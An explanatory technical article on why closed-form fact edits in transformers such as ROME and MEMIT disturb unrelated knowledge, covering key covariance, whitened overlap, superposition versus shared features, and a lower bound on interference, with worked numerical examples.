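# Why editing one fact in a transformer disturbs unrelated knowledge

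## How a fact edit changes a transformer's weights

A language model such as GPT-2 answers factual questions using its weights, the numbers set during training. Facts go out of date, training text contains mistakes, and retraining a large model to correct one answer is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed fact edits, which are small changes to a model's weights that aim to replace its answer to one factual question without affecting its other answers. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit changes only the object, so that the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris".

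Current editors usually make the model give the new answer, but they often change its answers about other subjects too. This side effect is usually called interference. Explanations of it are most exact for closed-form editors, which find their weight change by solving a least-squares problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the closed-form editor on which most of the others build.

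### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work. Every layer holds two modules. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each token position separately. Both modules add their output to the vector they read:

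$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^l$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the attention output, and $m^l$ is the MLP output. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, a description that the editing literature takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer only adds to this vector, so its output stays in the sum that all later layers read, unless a later layer cancels it. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token.

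The MLP has two weight matrices. In GPT-2 XL the first one expands the stream vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, a nonlinear function acts on each of these, and the second matrix, $W$, maps the result back to 1,600. The vector that enters $W$ is the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value, $v$, so that $Wk = v$. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are unrelated.)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the view of the MLP as a memory. It treats each hidden unit as a memory cell whose row in the first matrix detects a pattern in the text and whose row in the second holds what the cell adds to the output. Annotators looked at the text that most strongly activated 160 sampled units of a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every unit. But a single cell rarely determined a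 layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 cells, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it. The per-unit description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

In ROME, Meng and colleagues treat the whole activation vector as a single key and $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Such a memory stores many pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ in one matrix by choosing $W$ to minimize the total squared error of $Wk_i \approx v_i$. All the pairs share the same entries of $W$, so changing $W$ to fit one pair can affect the others.

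### A ROME edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on the same prompt: a clean run, a run with noise added to the subject's tokens, and a noisy run in which one internal vector is restored to its clean value. A vector matters more if restoring it recovers more of the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at layer 15 and the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of this effect came through the MLPs. ROME therefore edits $W$ in one middle layer, layer 18 in this model, using the key at the subject's last token.

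This justification has not held up well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at several layers each. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. Middle layers are good places to edit, but causal tracing does not explain why, and many facts seem to be stored outside the layers that editing methods change.

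ROME then computes the key of the edited subject, $k_e$. The state at the subject's last token depends on the text before it, so ROME runs the subject through the model with different short random prefixes before it and averages the resulting keys. Without prefixes, the overall editing score in GPT-2 XL dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

Gradient descent, with all weights frozen, finds the target value $v_e$, an MLP output vector that makes the new object likely after the prompt. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. This term matters because, when a prompt opens with the subject, the key at the subject's last token is the same whichever relation follows. Every prompt that opens with "Space Needle" therefore receives the new value in full. The protection is imperfect. After an edit that made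 Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

What remains is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_e$ for $k_e$ and otherwise fits the stored pairs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_e = v_e$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values. Write $C = KK^T$ for the key covariance and $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ for the residual, the gap between the value the edit wants and the value the model now returns. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_e^T$ with an unknown vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint gives the ROME update:

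$$\hat W = W + \frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The change is a rank-one matrix. It adds a multiple of the same vector $\delta$ to every output, and the row vector $(C^{-1}k_e)^T$ determines the multiple for each key. For $k_e$, the multiple is 1. The row vector also leaves a recognisable trace in the weights. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this trace in an attack that scores candidate keys against the update.

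A toy case with two-dimensional keys shows what $C$ does. Suppose the stored keys use the first axis heavily and the second hardly at all, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let $k_e = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_e = (0.01, 1)$. A key along the first axis receives about 1% of the residual, and a key along the second about 99%. With the identity matrix in place of $C$, each would receive half. So $C$ shifts the disturbance from directions that stored knowledge uses a lot to directions it uses little, and a fact stored in a little-used direction is disturbed more as a result. Nobody can list the keys a model actually stores, so editing methods estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. ROME uses 100,000 sampled keys, and its successor MEMIT uses about 44 million per layer, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

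A bug in the released ROME code complicates older results. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key of the bare prompt in others. The denominator $k_e^T C^{-1} k_e$ is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous. Single edits of this kind wrecked the whole model. Correcting the code stopped the sudden collapses in GPT-J but did not remove interference. The model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer for 80.6% of neighbouring facts after single edits, and for 59.5% after 5,000 edits in a row.

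### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, replaces the hard constraint with a penalty. In the notation of Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, it solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lambda\|\hat W K - WK\|^2 + \|\hat W K_E - V_E\|^2$$

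where $K_E$ and $V_E$ hold the keys and target values of all the new facts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of old knowledge against new. With $R = V_E - WK_E$ for the residuals, the solution adds $R K_E^T(\lambda C + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}$ to $W$.

For a single fact this reduces to $\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T / (\lambda + k_e^T C^{-1} k_e)$, which is the ROME update with a larger denominator. This weakens the edit and the disturbance slightly, in the same proportion. Consistent with this, when Gupta and colleagues made single edits with each objective in one layer, the neighbourhood scores in GPT-2 XL were 75.3 for ROME and 75.2 for MEMIT. In Llama-2 7B, MEMIT disturbed neighbours a little less (82.8 against 80.8 for ROME), but its edits also carried over to paraphrases less often. The choice between constraint and penalty seems to matter little for interference. AlphaEdit, a later editor, changes the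 problem more by confining the update to directions orthogonal to the protected keys.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It computes the change needed in the residual stream at layer 8, writes a sixth of it at layer 3, a fifth of what is still missing at layer 4, and so on until it writes the remainder at layer 8. After each step it recomputes the activations, because changing one layer alters the keys in all layers above.

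### What counts as interference

Interference is any change that an edit causes in how the model handles facts the edit was not meant to alter, including changes in probability too small to flip an answer. The standard test, from the CounterFact dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, is coarser. It uses ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the original object (for an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, the Louvre is a neighbour because it is also in Paris), and counts how often the true object stays more probable than the edit's new one. GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before any edit, 75.4% after a ROME edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. On facts drawn at random from another dataset, accuracy was 24.2% both before and after ROME's edits. A single ROME edit therefore does little damage, mainly to the model's knowledge of similar subjects.

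Some changes should follow from an edit. If an edit gives a country a new capital, the model should also change its answer about where the government sits. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for them. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling should change the model's answer to "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records", but if it also changes the model's answers about his mother or existing siblings, that is interference. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead uses "ripple effect" for the unwanted changes.

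It is sometimes unclear which other facts should change after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. The edit does not determine whether both are now American, Canadian or something else, so no one can say which further changes are errors. Neighbourhood tests mostly avoid this problem, since moving the Eiffel Tower does not change where the Louvre is.

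An edit can fail even when it does not collapse the model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) describes facts for which the averaged key differs sharply from the key of the bare prompt. Using averaged keys throughout stopped the model from collapsing on these facts, but the bare prompt did not retrieve the new value. Putting one of the editing prefixes in front of the test prompt raised the success rate to 100% in GPT-2 XL. An edit can also succeed while other knowledge is damaged. After 100 successive ROME edits to Llama-2 7B, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, still measured 93.3% success on the latest edit, but success over all edits so far had fallen to 52.3%. The score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge exam, had fallen from 46.8 to 25.5, which is about what guessing yields.

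### From an overlapping key to a changed answer

An edit affects another subject through that subject's key, $k_j$. If $k_e^T C^{-1} k_j$ is not zero, the edit adds a scaled copy of the residual to the layer's output for $k_j$. The whitened overlap is the size of that copy relative to what the edit adds for $k_e$. Two of the proposed mechanisms affect this overlap. Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, forces keys to overlap. A wrong estimate of $C$ leaves overlap that a better estimate would have suppressed.

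The value the layer returns for $k_j$ then shifts by that share of $\delta$. One such shift may be negligible, but small shifts can accumulate along directions that many entities and many edits share.

The shifted value enters the residual stream and passes through later layers, which can shrink or amplify the disturbance. The disturbance can also damage the arrangement of related concepts in the model's internal space. The model's answer changes only if the disturbance at the final layer exceeds the margin between the old answer and the next most likely one. A small shift in a value can therefore change an answer that was nearly tied with another, even though a large shift may leave every answer the same.

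The linear-memory view covers only part of this chain. For a one-layer edit, it describes the shifted value exactly, because the layer does multiply $W$ by $k$ and the edit doesn't change the earlier layers that produce the keys. It simplifies storage by assuming that each subject has one key and that training has brought $W$ to the least-squares optimum. Gupta and colleagues' version of the objective doesn't need the second assumption, since it only requires the old outputs $WK$ to stay the same, whatever they are.

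The view leaves out the first matrix and the nonlinear function, which produce the keys and so determine which subjects overlap. It also leaves out the other token positions, although the edited $W$ acts on every token of every text. Finally, it omits everything after the edited layer, including the normalisation that rescales the stream, the attention that copies information about the subject to the end of the prompt, and the later MLPs, whose keys change when the stream changes.

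## Overlapping keys and knowledge in superposition

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a formula for how much of an edit reaches the keys of other subjects and measured this quantity in eleven language models. They concluded that superposition is "the fundamental reason" why models fail after many edits. Their formula is correct for ROME edits, but their measurements do not establish the conclusion, because keys can also overlap when two subjects have something in common.

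### The interference term

The formula follows in one step from the ROME update. Multiplying the edited matrix by the key $k_j$ of some other subject gives

$$\hat W k_j = W k_j + \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}\,\delta = W k_j + p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta$$

Hu and colleagues call the added part, $p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta$, the interference term, where $p$ is the whitened overlap, the share of the residual $\delta$ that reaches $k_j$. If $p = 1$, the other subject's value moves as far as the edited one, and if $p$ is negative, it moves the opposite way. Any edit that changes something has a nonzero residual, so the other value stays the same only if $p = 0$. Over many edits the shifts add up, each with its own overlap and residual.

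The same coefficient determines how a new edit affects an earlier one. The extreme case is two edits to the same subject, which have almost the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this case with MEMIT on GPT-J. The cosine similarity of the two keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the edits were to different subjects. This result supports the formula for a closed-form editor, but not the superposition account, because two keys for the same subject would be almost the same even in a model with unlimited capacity.

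### Why whitened overlap matters more than the angle

The overlap can also be written as

$$p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{(C^{-1/2}k_e)^T (C^{-1/2}k_j)}{\|C^{-1/2}k_e\|^2}$$

Multiplying keys by $C^{-1/2}$, known as whitening, shrinks the directions in which stored keys tend to have large components and stretches those in which they have small ones, so that the keys spread equally in all directions. Editing the value stored at one key doesn't change the output for another if the two keys are orthogonal after whitening, whatever the angle between them was before.

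A small example shows the difference. Suppose a layer stores three keys in two dimensions: $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $k_2 = (0, 1)$ and $k_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & -0.24 \\ -0.24 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}$$

An edit to the first fact uses $C^{-1}k_1 = (0.68, -0.24)$, and the denominator $k_1^T C^{-1} k_1$ is 0.68. The edit therefore changes the output for the second key by $-0.24/0.68 = -0.35$ times the residual, and the output for the third by $(0.8 \times 0.68 - 0.6 \times 0.24)/0.68 = 0.59$ times the residual.

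| Key | Share of the residual, using $C$ | Share with the identity in place of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k_2 = (0, 1)$ | −0.35 | 0 |
| $k_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.59 | 0.8 |

With the identity matrix in place of the covariance, the ordinary dot product between keys determines how much the edit affects each of the other facts. The second fact is unaffected, while the third, whose key lies close to the first fact's key, receives 80% of the residual. Using the covariance shifts some of the damage from the third fact to the second.

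Any update that delivers the full residual to $k_1$ must give each key $(x, y)$ a share of $x + ty$ for some number $t$. The second key gets $t$ and the third gets $0.8 + 0.6t$, so a negative $t$ can disturb the third fact less but disturbs the second more. The sum of the two squared shares is smallest at $t = -0.35$, where it is 0.47, compared with 0.64 at $t = 0$. The least-squares solution uses this value regardless of how secure each answer is. If the second answer was nearly tied with another one, using the covariance could cause an error that the cruder update would have avoided.

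Whitened overlap also depends on direction. Editing the first fact passes 0.59 of the residual to the third, but editing the third passes 0.8 to the first. The numerator is the same, but the denominator is the squared whitened length of the edited fact's key. This asymmetry is one reason to be careful about reading $p$ as a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, as Hu and colleagues do. Another is that $p$ can be negative, and can exceed 1 if the other key is longer after whitening.

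### Overlap in eleven models

Hu and colleagues randomly chose 128 facts from CounterFact that all their models completed correctly. They recorded the key at the subject's last token in every layer, estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text, and computed $p$ for all pairs. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, GPT-J, Llama-3 8B, and Llama-3.1 8B.

Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Most were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. The values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues summarised this pattern with kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of a distribution's spread. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and to fall from early layers to late ones. The researchers interpreted high kurtosis as weak superposition,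 which would mean that larger models keep their facts further apart.

That reading needs some caution, because kurtosis measures the shape of a distribution, not its width. Doubling every overlap would double the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged. Kurtosis also depends heavily on a few outliers. In the first layer of GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 values for pairs of different facts are 1.00, and the next highest is 0.13.

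Those 14 values come from seven pairs, each counted in both directions. One pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues describe the pair's overlap in the first layer (layer 0) as above 0.95 in the four models they examined most closely, but their tables list values from 0.87 to 1.00, depending on the model and which man is the edited subject. They infer that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French, though they report no such edit.

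Spelling explains these pairs better than related knowledge does. The paper attributes them to related knowledge because both men were native speakers of Russian. But all seven pairs end in the same letters or digits, and so apparently in the same token. The other pairs include Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. One pairs the University of Washington with itself, because the sample contains it twice. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel and adds no position vector to its token embeddings, so the input to its first MLP depends only on the current token. Two names with the same last token therefore have exactly the same key, and $p$ must be 1. GPT-2 does add position vectors, and its first attention module runs before its first MLP, which would explain why its values of $p$ are slightly below 1.

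Editors usually write to layers after layer 0, as ROME and MEMIT do. By then, attention has had a chance to carry information from the rest of the name to the last token. Hu and colleagues also found overlap in those later layers of GPT-J, but they list the most strongly overlapping pairs only for layer 0, so the list gives little idea of which subjects an actual edit would disturb.

### Does the overlap come from a lack of room?

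Superposition occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to each other. Three dimensions, for example, can fit three features at right angles but not six. To conclude that superposition causes interference, one has to show that keys overlap because of this shortage of dimensions.

The 128 sampled facts can't themselves show superposition. Keys have 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, so 128 of them could all be orthogonal. Even if the facts are a sample from a much larger store, as Hu and colleagues could reply, nonzero overlap shows only that there are more keys than independent directions. If the stored keys were linearly independent and $C$ contained exactly those keys, every overlap between different keys would be zero, even for keys at a small angle. Every language model easily has more keys than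 independent directions, since every token of every text produces a key. A model can have far more keys than dimensions without having more features than dimensions, because one subject can have several features and many subjects can share one.

The overlaps in the three-key example could come from shared features or from superposition. If the first axis stands for "is in France" and the second for "is a museum", the first key could belong to Lyon, the second to the Prado in Madrid, and the third to the Louvre, which has both features. Two features fit in two dimensions without superposition, yet an edit to Lyon still passes 0.59 of its residual to the Louvre. The three keys could instead stand for three unrelated features in superposition in the same two dimensions. The matrix $C$, the overlaps and the interference would be identical, so measuring $p$ cannot distinguish the two cases.

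The typical overlap doesn't distinguish them either. In the last layer of the two Llama-3 models, angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while angles between the original keys did not. Whitening produces much of this pattern by itself, though Hu and colleagues took it as a sign that models tend to store facts orthogonally. Whitening spreads the keys equally over all $d_k$ directions, so for keys like those used to estimate $C$, the squared cosine of a pair averages roughly $1/d_k$ whatever the model has learned. That corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.018 in GPT-2 Small and 0.008 in GPT-J. This dependence on $d_k$ also accounts for at least part of the trend with size.

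The heavy tail is more informative. An overlap of 0.9 is about fifty times the typical value for GPT-2 Small, and a general shortage of dimensions seems unlikely to produce it for a few pairs of keys while leaving the rest nearly orthogonal. Such pairs almost certainly share something, even if only a last token.

Overlap caused by crowding should shrink as models get wider, but overlap caused by shared features may not, because a common city feature is useful for processing different cities in similar ways. Whitening weakens the effect of a feature that very many keys share, since $C$ is large in its direction. It does less to weaken the effect of a feature that only a few subjects share.

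### Evidence from individual neurons

Each coordinate of a key is the activation of one neuron, or hidden unit, in the MLP, so whether keys overlap depends on what neurons represent. Many researchers came to think that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition. If that is right, unrelated subjects share neurons by accident, which makes their keys overlap.

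In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong. The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In experiments on image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that neurons in small networks represented coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several.

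This would explain the trend with model size differently. Two subjects would overlap in a small model because one coarse neuron covers both, and they would separate in a larger model that has a neuron for each. Interference would then mainly affect related subjects, which fits the finding that a single ROME edit mostly harms the model's knowledge of the edited subject's neighbours. However, Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

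*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the model has to name either the evangelist or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The keys of these two facts share a coordinate because the answers share a word, and extra dimensions would not necessarily separate the keys.

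Fact editing, though, can cause interference whenever two subjects use the same neuron, even if the neuron never does two things at once. An edit changes the weights leaving a neuron, and the change applies in every context where the neuron is active. A neuron that does one job in texts about software and another in texts about religion would pass Shone and Dunlap's test, but changing its outgoing weights to edit a fact about one subject would still interfere with the other.

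Sparsity also matters, because two keys with no active neurons in common have a dot product of zero. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose MLPs consist of many "expert" blocks, with each token using only a few. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

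Other models look less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If each token needs a fifth of the neurons, and different subjects use independent sets, any two subjects still share about a fifth of the neurons each one needs.

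Weak activations are also a problem for the argument from sparsity. A closed-form edit uses every coordinate of the key, including small ones that may barely affect the model's predictions. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which keys are usually small, so these weak activations could contribute substantially to whitened overlap.

Even if each neuron represented only one feature, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and polysemantic neurons as separate concepts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assume that neurons are polysemantic. They add that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The first MLP matrix reads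 from that stream, so superposition there could carry over into the keys.

This evidence suggests that the large overlaps more likely come from shared features than from crowding. It doesn't establish how much of the small overlap between unrelated subjects comes from crowding. Because an edit touches a great many other facts, the combined effect of those small overlaps could still matter.

### Does forgetting follow overlap?

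In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues measured overlap but did not measure the damage from editing. In another experiment, they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. This shows that repeated editing does harm, but they did not compare the decline for each fact with its overlap. The bug in the original ROME code may also have contributed to the decline if they used that version.

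Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model invented facts about which country a place is in, then measured how many real facts it forgot. They varied how closely the invented names resembled real ones. The most similar names recombined tokens from real place names, so that Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". The least similar were random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. Two intermediate conditions replaced one or two tokens of each recombined name with tokens like those in the identifiers. Each condition had 10,000 facts, with the same question template and real countries as answers.

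Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented names and of real cities. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to tell cities from other things. The table gives both measures alongside forgetting, defined as the drop from peak accuracy on real facts kept out of training.

| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Forgetting (percentage points) |
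|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Recombined place names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Conditions with more overlap also showed more forgetting. The cosine figures are from the last layer, but the order of the conditions was the same in every layer except the earliest. The probe results were less reliable. One of two smaller repeat runs reproduced their ordering, and the other showed no difference between the conditions.

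Kaplan and colleagues also varied the number of facts. Accuracy on real facts fell by nearly 40 points with a million recombined names but by about 4 with a million random identifiers, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply ran out of space, since a million extra facts did little harm when their names looked unlike real ones. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or with random labels made almost no difference, so the keys mattered much more than the answers.

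To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues use the same kind of linear memory as ROME. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of a candidate answer for another subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_j\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output vector of the candidate answer, $u_a$ is that of the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. A real fact is lost once the accumulated changes exceed its margin. In line with this, facts that a model knew only unreliably suffered more. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, accuracy on such facts fell by 18 to 19 points, compared with 11 to 12 for well-known facts.

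A possible confound is that every random identifier begins with the same prefix, and the intermediate names contain tokens from the same pool. The model might have learned to use these tokens as a cue for the new facts, which would protect real cities for a reason other than low overlap in the original model. The four conditions also cover only one relation.

Most importantly, the experiment tests fine-tuning, not closed-form edits. Fine-tuning in this experiment changed all the weights, including those that produce the keys, and the internal representations of real cities drifted about twice as far with recombined names as with random identifiers. A ROME edit leaves the keys at its layer unchanged. The two methods also weight overlap differently. A gradient step uses the plain dot product between keys, as in the three-key example with the identity matrix, while ROME first multiplies by $C^{-1}$.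 If Wikipedia text makes heavy use of the directions that place names share, ROME would suppress much of the overlap that mattered in this experiment, and the four kinds of names might differ much less in the damage they cause.

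## How much interference an exact edit cannot avoid

Using the key covariance reduces an edit's interference, but only down to a limit. Among all edits that make the layer return exactly the target value, the ROME update causes the least disturbance summed over the keys in $C$.

### Deriving the floor

Let $\Delta = \hat W - W$ be any change to the matrix that hits its target, so that $\Delta k_e = \delta$. The value at another key $k_i$ then moves by $\Delta k_i$. Summing the squared lengths of these moves over the $N$ keys in $C$ gives

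$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Delta k_i\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T) = \|\Delta C^{1/2}\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The condition $\Delta k_e = \delta$ is the same as $(\Delta C^{1/2})(C^{-1/2}k_e) = \delta$. No matrix can stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, so $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $\|\Delta C^{1/2}\|_F^2$ times $k_e^T C^{-1} k_e$. Rearranging gives the floor:

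$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Delta k_i\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

ROME moves each value by $p(k_e, k_i)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the whitened overlap. The squares of these overlaps add up to exactly $1/(k_e^T C^{-1} k_e)$, the smallest total any exact edit can achieve. This minimum follows mathematically from the least-squares problem, so it holds whatever the model has learned, but only for the keys that $C$ contains. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for the average over keys instead of the sum.

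Statisticians call the denominator the leverage of the key. *Kernel quadrature with DPPs* (2019) defines both leverage and cross-leverage, which is the numerator of $p$. The leverage of a key in $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and is high if few other keys use the same directions. In the three-key example from the previous section, editing the first fact changes the three values by 1, −0.35 and 0.59 times the residual. The squares of these multipliers, 1, 0.125 and 0.346, add up to 1.47, or $1/0.68$. The table gives the floor for an edit to each key, in units of the squared residual.

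| Edited key | Leverage | Floor | Part that falls on the other two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = (1, 0)$ | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| $k_2 = (0, 1)$ | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| $k_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The third key is the most expensive to edit because it lies between the other two and shares a direction with each.

### The change at a typical key

The three leverages in the table add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general they add up to the rank of the key matrix, a property that *Generalized Leverage Scores* (2022) also uses. With many more keys than dimensions, the rank is normally $d_k$, so the average leverage is $d_k/N$. An edit to a key of average leverage therefore has a floor of $\|\delta\|^2 N/d_k$. Dividing by the $N$ keys and taking the square root gives the typical (root-mean-square) change at one key:

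$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This is 1.25% of the residual in GPT-2 XL, where $d_k$ is 6,400, and about 0.8% in GPT-J, where it is 16,384. The number of keys cancels out, so sampling more text does not change the estimate.

The floor is higher for keys in heavily used directions. If a key occurs $m$ times in $C$, its leverage is at most $1/m$ and the floor is at least $m\|\delta\|^2$, because a layer can't return different values for identical keys. When the copies come from different passages about the edited subject, they should all receive the new value, so the floor overstates the interference from editing a subject that the text mentions often. But almost all of the change is interference if the copies come from a common word that appears in texts on every topic.

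*BetaEdit* (2026) reports that on Llama 3, writing each edit at the last token of the prompt, often a word like "is", cut the success rate to 54.7% after 300 edits and had effectively corrupted the model by 2,000. Writing at the subject allowed 10,000 edits. Low leverage would be expected to produce a difference in this direction. But edits written at the same word also have similar keys and so overwrite one another, which is how *BetaEdit* explains the result.

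Liu and colleagues use leverage to choose where to write a long passage into a model. They split the passage at tokens whose keys have high leverage, because a given change causes the least interference there. Their full method also protects earlier edits and heavily used directions, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of choosing tokens by leverage.

The average change of 1% can be spread unevenly across facts. The floor fixes the total squared change for a given edit, so if a few keys overlap strongly with the edited one, the rest must change less. With the 100,000 keys that ROME samples, the floor for a key of average leverage in GPT-2 XL is about 15.6 times the squared residual. Ten keys with an overlap of 0.9 would account for more than half of this, and the typical change at the others would fall below 0.9%. The squared change at one such key equals the total for about 5,200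 typical ones. The heavy-tailed overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured therefore suggest that much of the damage falls on a small share of facts, while most hardly change.

### Why a changed value need not change an answer

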